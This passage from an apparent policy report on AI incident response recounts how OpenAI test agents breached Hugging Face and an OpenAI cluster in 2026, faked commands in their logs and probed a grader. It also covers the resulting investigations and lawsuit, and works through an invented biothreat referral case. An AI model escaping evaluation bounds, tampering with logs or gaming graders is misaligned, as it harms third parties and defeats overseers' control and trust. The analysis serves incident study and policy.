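| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it crashed | OpenAI found the administrator-level break-in, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing |
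| 8–10 July | Built a new message board, got back onto the internet and found 14 exposed Hugging Face logins | OpenAI did not detect the new activity |
| 11–13 July | Ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories | Hugging Face cut off the attack |
| 16–17 July | Were still working their way into OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
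| 19–21 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to its agents. It connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly the next day |

KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. The police therefore had a crime report for several days before anyone knew that the intruders were an AI company's test agents.

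The two companies identified the culprit by comparing records, and neither could have been sure without the other's. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack, and that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Hugging Face then wrote the first detailed account, a 23-page report to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026).

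#### The outside investigation

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

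Within hours of building the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions as a motive, though it agrees that worry about the grader kept many agents going. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent got its flag, so the attack gained them nothing.

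Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The transcripts included the agents' private reasoning. To test the fuller set, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

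METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It needed the models because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, did most of the reading. METR found that Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's harmless-sounding note covered a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators could not rule out that Sol had lied to them.

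The agents also tampered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts contain faked commands, in which the log shows one action while the agent performed another. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests. The message board is harder to verify, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator control of the cluster that ran it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the board, since every attempt it saw to delete a message failed.

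The investigators could not choose their own scope and agreed with OpenAI on seven questions covering 26 June to 13 July. These left out the earlier messages in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards and whether its planned repairs would work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full independent investigation, which could take weeks or months, should also trace the misbehaviour to its origins in training and assess the developer's remedies.

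OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad terms of the investigation, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted it. The investigators also disclosed that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their findings, but reviewers who depend on invitations will probably soften some of their wording.

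#### OpenAI's own review

OpenAI, which had the widest access, published its account on 26 August, the same day as METR. It made embarrassing admissions, including that a team had seen warning signs in late May and that the leaders handling the July outage had missed the significance of the message board. The technical report also describes the alert of 27 June, after which staff let the test continue. The timeline in OpenAI's shorter summary, which is all most people will read, omits that alert.

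An after-action review would normally examine who made the decision of 27 June, what they had seen, and whether they could have stopped the test. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents, and METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards. The two reports therefore explain the agents' reasoning in much more detail than the staff's.

OpenAI also claims that its monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, had it been running on this test. This is plausible, but the claim is about the August version of the system, after OpenAI had studied the incident. The version available in early July may not have raised the same alert.

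Some of OpenAI's changes are specific enough for an outsider to test. For the most severe alerts, for example, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An evaluator could trigger such an alert without warning and time the response.

#### California's lawsuit

State attorneys general wanted more information than OpenAI had published. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena in August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites Reuters' finding that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI.

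California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew was flawed. It also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

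OpenAI told California's investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two totals may not count the same kinds of event, but the difference is a reason to doubt that voluntary disclosure is complete, since OpenAI gave the larger number only when an official with legal powers asked.

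California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged practices. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem and that it has been open about its own, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. She also reports that the complaint draws on OpenAI's own published studies, including one that found its agents could suppress monitoring alerts.

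#### What carries over to misuse

Several problems would have been much the same if a criminal had directed the agents. A team that saw the early signs did not get that information to the people who could act, and the victim and the developer each held half the evidence. A criminal's agents could fake their logs too, so investigators should copy the records from systems the agents cannot access.

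Outsiders would find it harder to get transcripts in a misuse case. OpenAI could show METR complete transcripts within weeks because they came from its own test agents. A customer's conversations are private, and in a criminal case prosecutors and defence lawyers would influence who reads them. An outside evaluator might have to work from reproduced prompts or wait until the trial ends.

The reviewers would also face questions that did not arise at Hugging Face, such as what the user intended and whether the developer should have called the police earlier. Those are partly questions for a court, and answering them in public during a prosecution could prejudice the trial.

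### Candour and liability

As the California case illustrates, a developer's opponents will quote a frank review against the company, but they will accuse it of hiding something if it publishes little. Company lawyers will usually prefer to risk that accusation because they can control that risk.

Crash victims can't use NTSB reports in their lawsuits, but they can use the factual reports of individual investigators. Those investigators may testify about what they observed, but not about who was to blame. Witnesses and manufacturers can therefore speak to the board without having its conclusions used against them in those lawsuits.

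Under NASA's aviation reporting system, pilots and other aviation staff who report an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, even if the regulator learns of it some other way. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that staff trust the system, although nobody knows how many would report without this protection.

The EU Code's statement that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing gives much less protection. It stops a regulator from treating the act of reporting as a confession, but it does not clearly keep the contents the lawyers are worried about out of a victim's lawsuit.

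Victims have a strong case against shielding too many records from disclosure, since they often cannot prove negligence without the company's records. Florida voters accepted a version of this argument in 2004, when they gave patients a constitutional right to see hospitals' records of medical mistakes. Hospitals later argued that a federal law protecting safety reviews overrode that right, but the state's Supreme Court ruled for a patient's family in 2017, partly because Florida already required hospitals to create the records. The public has likewise learned much of what the Tumbler Ridge shooter told ChatGPT because families sued and a judge unsealed most of the conversations.

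The aviation rule is fair to victims because an independent agency collects the facts and publishes them. AI has no such agency, so if legislators gave a developer's own review the same protection, they might shield the only detailed account of an incident. A better rule would protect an independent reviewer's conclusions and what staff tell that reviewer, but add no protection for the developer's own report and records.

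This would make companies somewhat less frank in what they write themselves. That is tolerable if the independent reviewer can demand the underlying records, but much harder to accept if the reviewer needs an invitation, as METR did.

### Exercises with AI scenarios

Real incidents are rare, so responders also need to rehearse. The usual format is a tabletop exercise, in which participants meet, receive news of a fictional incident in stages and say what they would do.

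The US Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between CISA and private companies, ran the government's first exercise with industry on AI security incidents in June 2024. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through an attack on an AI-enabled system. A second exercise that September, at the San Francisco headquarters of the data company Scale AI, simulated an AI incident in the financial sector.

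CISA publicly described its two 2024 tabletop exercises on AI security incidents as lessons in how companies and government should exchange information. In January 2025, with contributions from about 150 specialists, it turned those lessons into a playbook that has checklists of what to report and explains what CISA does with the information. The playbook suggests that participants had lacked a common idea of what to share and with whom. CISA's public announcements give little detail about which decisions went badly, how long anything took or where participants disagreed, so other organisations can copy the checklists but cannot learn much from the mistakes behind them.

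Both exercises also concerned attacks on computer systems, so they did not test what happens when a chatbot user threatens a school and the local police may never have dealt with the developer before. An exercise for that case would need the developer's safety reviewers and lawyers, ordinary detectives, a safety institute and a regulator. Observers could measure how long it takes to reach an officer with authority to act, and check whether the police can open the files they receive and whether anyone records a request to keep an account open. The organisers should include false alarms, because a team that expects every case to be real will learn to call the police about everything.

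Few governments seem ready to hold such reviews and exercises regularly. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* draws on a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in December 2025. One of its headings is "Response capacity exists on paper only". The participants noted that most AI incidents come to light through journalism, social media and lawsuits. They also thought that regulators rarely have both the expertise to interpret a developer's disclosures and the power to act on them. The Future Society presents these as ideas with notable support among participants, not as a consensus.

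*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a broader comparison published in November 2026, scored 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the study for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. Fewer than 30% of the countries, or seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study lists emergency response, improvement through post-incident reviews, and cross-border exercises among the most evident gaps.

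These results probably understate what some governments do, because unannounced exercises would not count. They may also overstate what others do, since a published plan can earn credit even if nobody has tried to follow it.

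## A worked example of the first 72 hours

The following case is invented, including its people, companies and figures, but the laws are real. It is set in March 2027, after the New York and Illinois reporting laws have taken effect.

On a Tuesday at 9 a.m., a large American developer's filters flag a paying customer. Over nine days he has asked the developer's chatbot about growing a dangerous pathogen. When it refused, he reworded his questions until it answered some of them. He has named no target or date. That afternoon a hospital in the same region admits its fourth adult with a severe lung illness that doctors cannot explain. Neither the developer nor the hospital knows about the other's case.

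The developer is big enough for the state laws to apply in full, and it is a member of the Frontier Model Forum. The local FBI office and the county health department have already signed a memorandum of understanding.

| Hour | Who acts | What they do | On what authority | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer's software | Flags the account | Terms of service | Filter scores, model version |
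| 1 | Safety reviewer and biology specialist | Read the conversations | Terms of service | Their judgement and what they could see |
| 2 | A named employee | Freezes and copies the records | The company's control of its own data | The first entries in the custody log |
| 4 | Developer's duty manager | Calls the FBI's WMD coordinator | Emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act | Time, officer's name, facts given |
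| 7 | County epidemiologist | Calls the same coordinator | The MOU, and the health privacy rule's exception for serious threats | The trigger for the call |
| 9 | FBI and health officials | Hold the joint threat assessment | The MOU | The outcome, the reasons and any dissent |
| 12 | Developer | Asks the safety institute for help | Their testing agreement | Prompts used, hash of the model |
| 22 | Developer | Warns other developers | The Forum's agreement | Text, label and recipients |
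| 25 | FBI | Searches the user's home | A judge's warrant | Everything it seizes |
| 30 | FBI and health officials | Open a joint investigation | The MOU | When the developer learns of it |
| 34 | Health department | Makes the first public statement | State public health law | What it left out and why |

### From the flag to the referral

Most people who ask a chatbot about pathogens are students, researchers or novelists, so the reviewer starts by looking for an innocent explanation. This user has given three different ones in nine days. The reviewer can see that he is lying but cannot tell whether the chatbot's answers would work, so the company keeps a biology specialist on call. Without one, the reviewer might simply ban the user and move on to the next flag, leaving him with whatever he has already learned.

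The freeze comes before any ban, so software that automatically closes accounts at a high score would do these steps in the wrong order. The employee also looks for linked accounts and finds one opened with the same payment card.

The referral is a close decision. Under the test OpenAI used in June 2025, credible and imminent planning, the company might not call, because the user has given no target or date. But a biological attack could hurt many more people than a shooting, and the first visible sign of one may be people falling ill, so it makes sense to call on weaker evidence.

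The duty manager first describes the case to the coordinator without naming the user. The coordinator thinks the danger is real, so the manager provides the name, the address and the messages that show the threat, and withholds everything else unless the police get a warrant. If the manager had used a general tip line, the report could have waited behind thousands of others. She can share this information without asking an executive because the company's leaders approved the criteria in advance.

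The coordinator asks her in writing to keep the account open for 48 hours. She agrees, as long as a stricter filter blocks every question about biology. The FBI has no wiretap order, so the delay is mainly to avoid alerting the user before a search.

### The threat assessment call

At 2 p.m., hour 5, the hospital reports its four patients to the county health department. Two hours later the county epidemiologist calls the FBI's coordinator, because the MOU lists several adults with the same unexplained illness as a trigger. The coordinator is the first person to hear about both the patients and the chatbot user. If the hospital had waited for a laboratory result, or the developer had called the FBI office nearest its own headquarters, the two reports might have stayed in separate offices for days.

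The developer's specialist joins the 6 p.m. conference call for ten minutes to explain what the user asked and what the model answered, and to take questions. The specialist leaves before health officials discuss the patients, because the specialist does not need their medical details and the company may later have a legal interest in how the group classifies the event.

The match between the user and the illness is worrying but could be a coincidence. Suppose that a region has six unexplained clusters of illness a year, and that doctors take a week to explain each one. The chance that the region has an unexplained cluster on any given day is then 6 ÷ 52, or about 12%. Suppose also that developers make 100 referrals like this one a year across similar regions, and that one of them involves a real attack already under way. About 11 of the other 99 would coincide with a cluster by chance. One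 of about 12 matches would then be a real attack, so a match raises the probability of an attack from 1% to about 8%.

That is too low to treat the user as a proven attacker, but high enough to keep a laboratory open all night. The group classes the event as a possible threat. The FBI and CDC's procedure is vague about how closely to cooperate at that stage, so the group sets its own tasks:

- the state laboratory tests the patients' samples overnight
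- a health officer and a detective interview the patients together
- the FBI checks the user's background and applies for warrants for his accounts and home
- everyone rejoins the call when the laboratory has a result, or at 3 p.m. on Wednesday at the latest

The danger at this point is that one side will stop treating the event as suspicious without telling the other, as the police did in Amesbury. The notes therefore list the people who disagree with the classification, and any of them can reconvene the call.

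### The second day

At 9 p.m. on Tuesday the developer sends CAISI, the American safety institute, a notice like the one in the warehouse case. Nobody there is required to answer at that hour, so the FBI takes the urgent question of what officers might find in the house to its own specialists and the CDC. The institute's answer arrives on Thursday morning, too late to help the search team, but the developer uses it to check its fix.

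The developer also drafts a warning to the Forum's other members that omits the user's name, his region and the pathogen, and gives the FBI four hours to object. Some companies plan to use more public channels. NVIDIA's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists its security bulletin as the way to notify other developers of severe risks. A public bulletin works for a flaw that everyone must fix, but a suspect can also read it.

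A judge signs the warrants overnight. Before the search, the FBI tells the health department the address and time so that the department can prepare to protect the neighbours. Officers arrest the user and find a home laboratory. At 1 p.m. the state laboratory identifies the patients' illness as the one he had asked about. By 3 p.m. the group has reclassified the event as a likely threat and opened a joint investigation. The FBI leads the criminal side, and the health department leads the care and tracing of patients.

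### When the legal reports fall due

The developer does not yet know the laboratory result. The New York and Illinois reporting deadlines start when the developer reasonably believes that a critical safety incident has occurred, so the FBI can unintentionally delay the reports by not sharing the result. In this case, the coordinator calls the developer at 3 p.m. on Wednesday, hour 30, and both sides log the call.

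The company would do better to file the report without waiting for certainty that the model gave expert-level help or that more than 50 people are in danger. The report is short, and the company can amend it later. Its lawyers could argue that the deadline has still not started, because nobody has shown either of these things.

| Report | Latest time in this case |
|---|---|
| Notice of imminent danger to life, to any suitable authority | Thursday, 3 p.m. (hour 54) |
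| New York and Illinois | Saturday, 3 p.m. (hour 102) |
| California | Thursday of the third week |

The developer can meet the 24-hour duty by telling the FBI, but only if it gives the officers the facts of the incident, and the log should record that it did. The 72-hour reports are due after the first 72 hours of the case, so they are useful to the states but come too late to guide the emergency response. The company may also owe a report to the EU AI Office, although lawyers could dispute whether the European rules cover deaths and injuries in America.

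### The first public statement

The health department speaks first, at 7 p.m. on Wednesday, because people need medical advice more urgently than news of the arrest. The FBI has read the text and asked for one change, to remove the name of the suspect's street. The statement says:

> Five people in our area are seriously ill with a lung infection. We are investigating whether someone spread it deliberately. If you have a fever and trouble breathing, phone your doctor or the number below before you travel. We do not yet know how many people came into contact with it. We will give another update at 10 a.m. tomorrow, even if we have learned nothing new.

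The statement leaves out the chatbot and the developer because naming them would not help anyone avoid the illness. The officials record both omissions, who agreed to them and when they will reconsider. If a reporter already knows about the chatbot, the developer should confirm that it is helping the authorities and decline to discuss any user. A flat denial could be disproved within hours and make people doubt the medical advice too.

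The agencies could also contradict each other. If the FBI tells reporters there is no danger while doctors are still tracing patients, some people with symptoms will stay at home instead of seeking care.

### Changing one fact

#### The illness proves natural

Suppose the laboratory instead finds Legionnaires' disease, a pneumonia people can catch from contaminated water droplets, and traces it to a hotel's cooling system. The health department continues to respond, treating it as an ordinary outbreak. It warns the hotel's guests and stops sharing patients' details with the police.

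The FBI still has to find out why the user lied repeatedly to get help with a pathogen. The most likely mistake would be to drop both inquiries because one of them had an innocent explanation. The search would still go ahead if a judge found enough evidence without relying on the patients, and the developer would still repair the model and warn its rivals. The developer would not have to file a state report, because the model had not contributed to any harm.

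If the user turns out to be harmless, the developer should tell the reviewers so they can learn from the false alarm, and should consider restoring his account.

#### Anyone can download the model

If the user runs the model on his own computer, there is no flag, review, freeze or referral, and the case starts with the hospital's call at hour 5. The group on the conference call knows about four patients but nothing about a suspect, so detectives must begin with the patients' movements and any earlier threats. They may not learn that AI was involved until they seize a laptop, perhaps weeks later.

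The police themselves then have to preserve the model file and the chats. If the user rented computing power to run the model, the hosting company may have logs, and the police can send it a preservation request. The safety institute can test the file without anybody's permission. But the developer cannot close an account or repair copies already downloaded, so a warning to other developers achieves less. If its model is above the states' computing threshold, the developer may still have to report to those states once the police tell it what happened.

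#### The suspect is in another country

Suppose the user and the hospital are in Canada. The developer still calls the FBI, as OpenAI did in the Brazilian case. The FBI passes the warning to the RCMP, which leads the criminal case, while Canadian health officials assess the illness. Canada must also notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours if it judges that the outbreak could become an international emergency.

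The calls take longer because more people have to make them. At each handover, someone may also summarise the messages and lose a detail, so the developer should send the FBI a file that others can forward unchanged. An emergency disclosure might be enough to find the suspect, but Canadian prosecutors may need a formal request to obtain the full records for a trial. In the meantime, the two countries' 24-hour contact points can have the data preserved.

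If the request came from a state that jails its critics, the developer should seek the FBI's view on whether the outbreak was real before identifying anyone.

#### The developer is already under investigation

Suppose that the Illinois attorney general is suing the developer for failing to refer an earlier user to the police. The response team should still make the call at hour 4, without waiting for the defence lawyers, because a life may depend on it. The lawsuit may help preserve evidence, because the company should already have stopped deleting relevant records.

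Several later steps do change. An outside examiner repeats the search of the company's servers, and the police receive the hashes immediately. The developer gives its account to the threat assessment group in writing instead of joining the call. The safety institute checks that the model it receives matches a hash the police already hold. Reviewers who worked on the earlier case may want their own lawyers before they give statements.

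Reporting becomes the most awkward step, because Illinois requires the developer to send its incident report to the attorney general even though the attorney general is also the plaintiff. The company's lawyers will probably cut the description to the legal minimum.

### What the published playbooks cover

The standard American guide to incident response is NIST's Special Publication 800-61. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025), defines an incident partly as a violation of acceptable use policies. Read literally, that covers a customer who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon. But all seven of the guide's examples are attacks on computer systems, and the advice is written for cases where the attacker is an intruder.

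Some of that advice would still help the invented developer, which should consider naming one person to lead the response, track the status of every action and write an after-action report. Nelson and colleagues warn that letting an attack continue so the team can gather evidence can be dangerous, and that the team should consult its lawyers first. They treat formal chain-of-custody procedures as optional because most malware cases never reach a prosecutor, but in a biological case the developer should follow them from the start.

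Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to notify law enforcement according to criteria in the response plan and with management approval, but they do not suggest criteria or say whom to call. Requiring approval is also risky for a developer, because it may lead to a dispute like the one over who made the Tumbler Ridge decision. Managers can avoid this by approving the criteria beforehand and letting the duty manager decide whether to call the police, as the invented company did.

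The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative's AI playbook applies to a narrower set of events. Raunak and Cihon use its definition for their category of attacks on AI systems. The hypothetical user did not break into any system, so his case falls outside that definition. The playbook's checklists are for sharing information with CISA, which has no part in this example. A company could adapt them to warn rivals, but they would not help it reach a detective or a doctor.

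The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, is mainly for organisations that use AI in their own operations. It rates a system by whether staff can see what it is doing and whether they can stop one faulty part without shutting down the rest. In the invented case, the first criterion would encourage the developer to log everything that shaped the model's answers, and the second would favour blocking one subject over taking the chatbot offline. The guide's three scenarios involve a warehouse agent that ships goods by mistake, a business assistant trained on mislabelled data, and a call centre bot that wrongly promises free returns. The guide also proposes a network for early warnings about flaws in AI systems. It has no step for contacting the police, and the closest its scenarios come to a criminal is someone who tampers with a company's data.

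The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA does not apply either, because it covers agents that act without instructions, and the chatbot in this fictional example did what its user asked.

*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) is less official but deals more directly with the hard decisions. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. The guidebook lists nine topics that a response policy should cover, including who makes decisions, when to watch an attacker and when to step in, and how to keep the chain of custody. It also advises having a short-term containment plan before any AI system goes into use, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. Brennen and a partner firm studied 169 publicly reported incidents between 1988 and 2021 and found that 95% were unintentional. That may help explain why guidance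 concentrates on malfunctions, although the sample ends before chatbots became widely available.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls current response practices "fragmented and sometimes improvised". The more than 20 experts and leaders consulted for the paper ranked incident response playbooks third among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security. The paper recommends separate playbooks for AI providers, the companies that deploy their models, and regulators. It mentions coordination with law enforcement only as a topic on which targets of AI-enabled attacks may need guidance. The actions it suggests for providers are technical, such as revoking access or returning to an earlier version of the model.

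None of these documents explains how a developer should find the right police officer, what to say before naming a user, or how to work with a health department. The FBI and CDC's 2015 handbook is the closest guide to the middle of the invented case, but it doesn't cover chatbots. A developer would have to combine the two kinds of guidance itself, preferably before an incident.

NIST plans to fill part of the gap. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon announced two projects. One will update cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI, and the other will recommend how to respond to misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety. Advice on a case like this belongs in the second project. At the same workshop, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, was still asking what guidance would suit incidents in which only the attacker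 uses AI, and which real examples would justify changing 800-61.

By November, NIST had published its report on the workshop. Its list of future work included an update to SP 800-61, help for developers preparing for incidents, and more work on monitoring and collecting evidence. The list did not mention finished recommendations on misuse.

Police and health departments may have had little influence on the plans so far. NIST held breakout sessions on misuse at the workshop and invited developers, incident responders, academics, cybersecurity professionals and government bodies. The published lists of speakers and panellists include Google, Amazon's cloud business, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, but no police force or health agency. Police or health officials may have attended without speaking. NIST could still ask an FBI coordinator and a state epidemiologist to review the draft, and could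 test it on a case like this one before publishing it.
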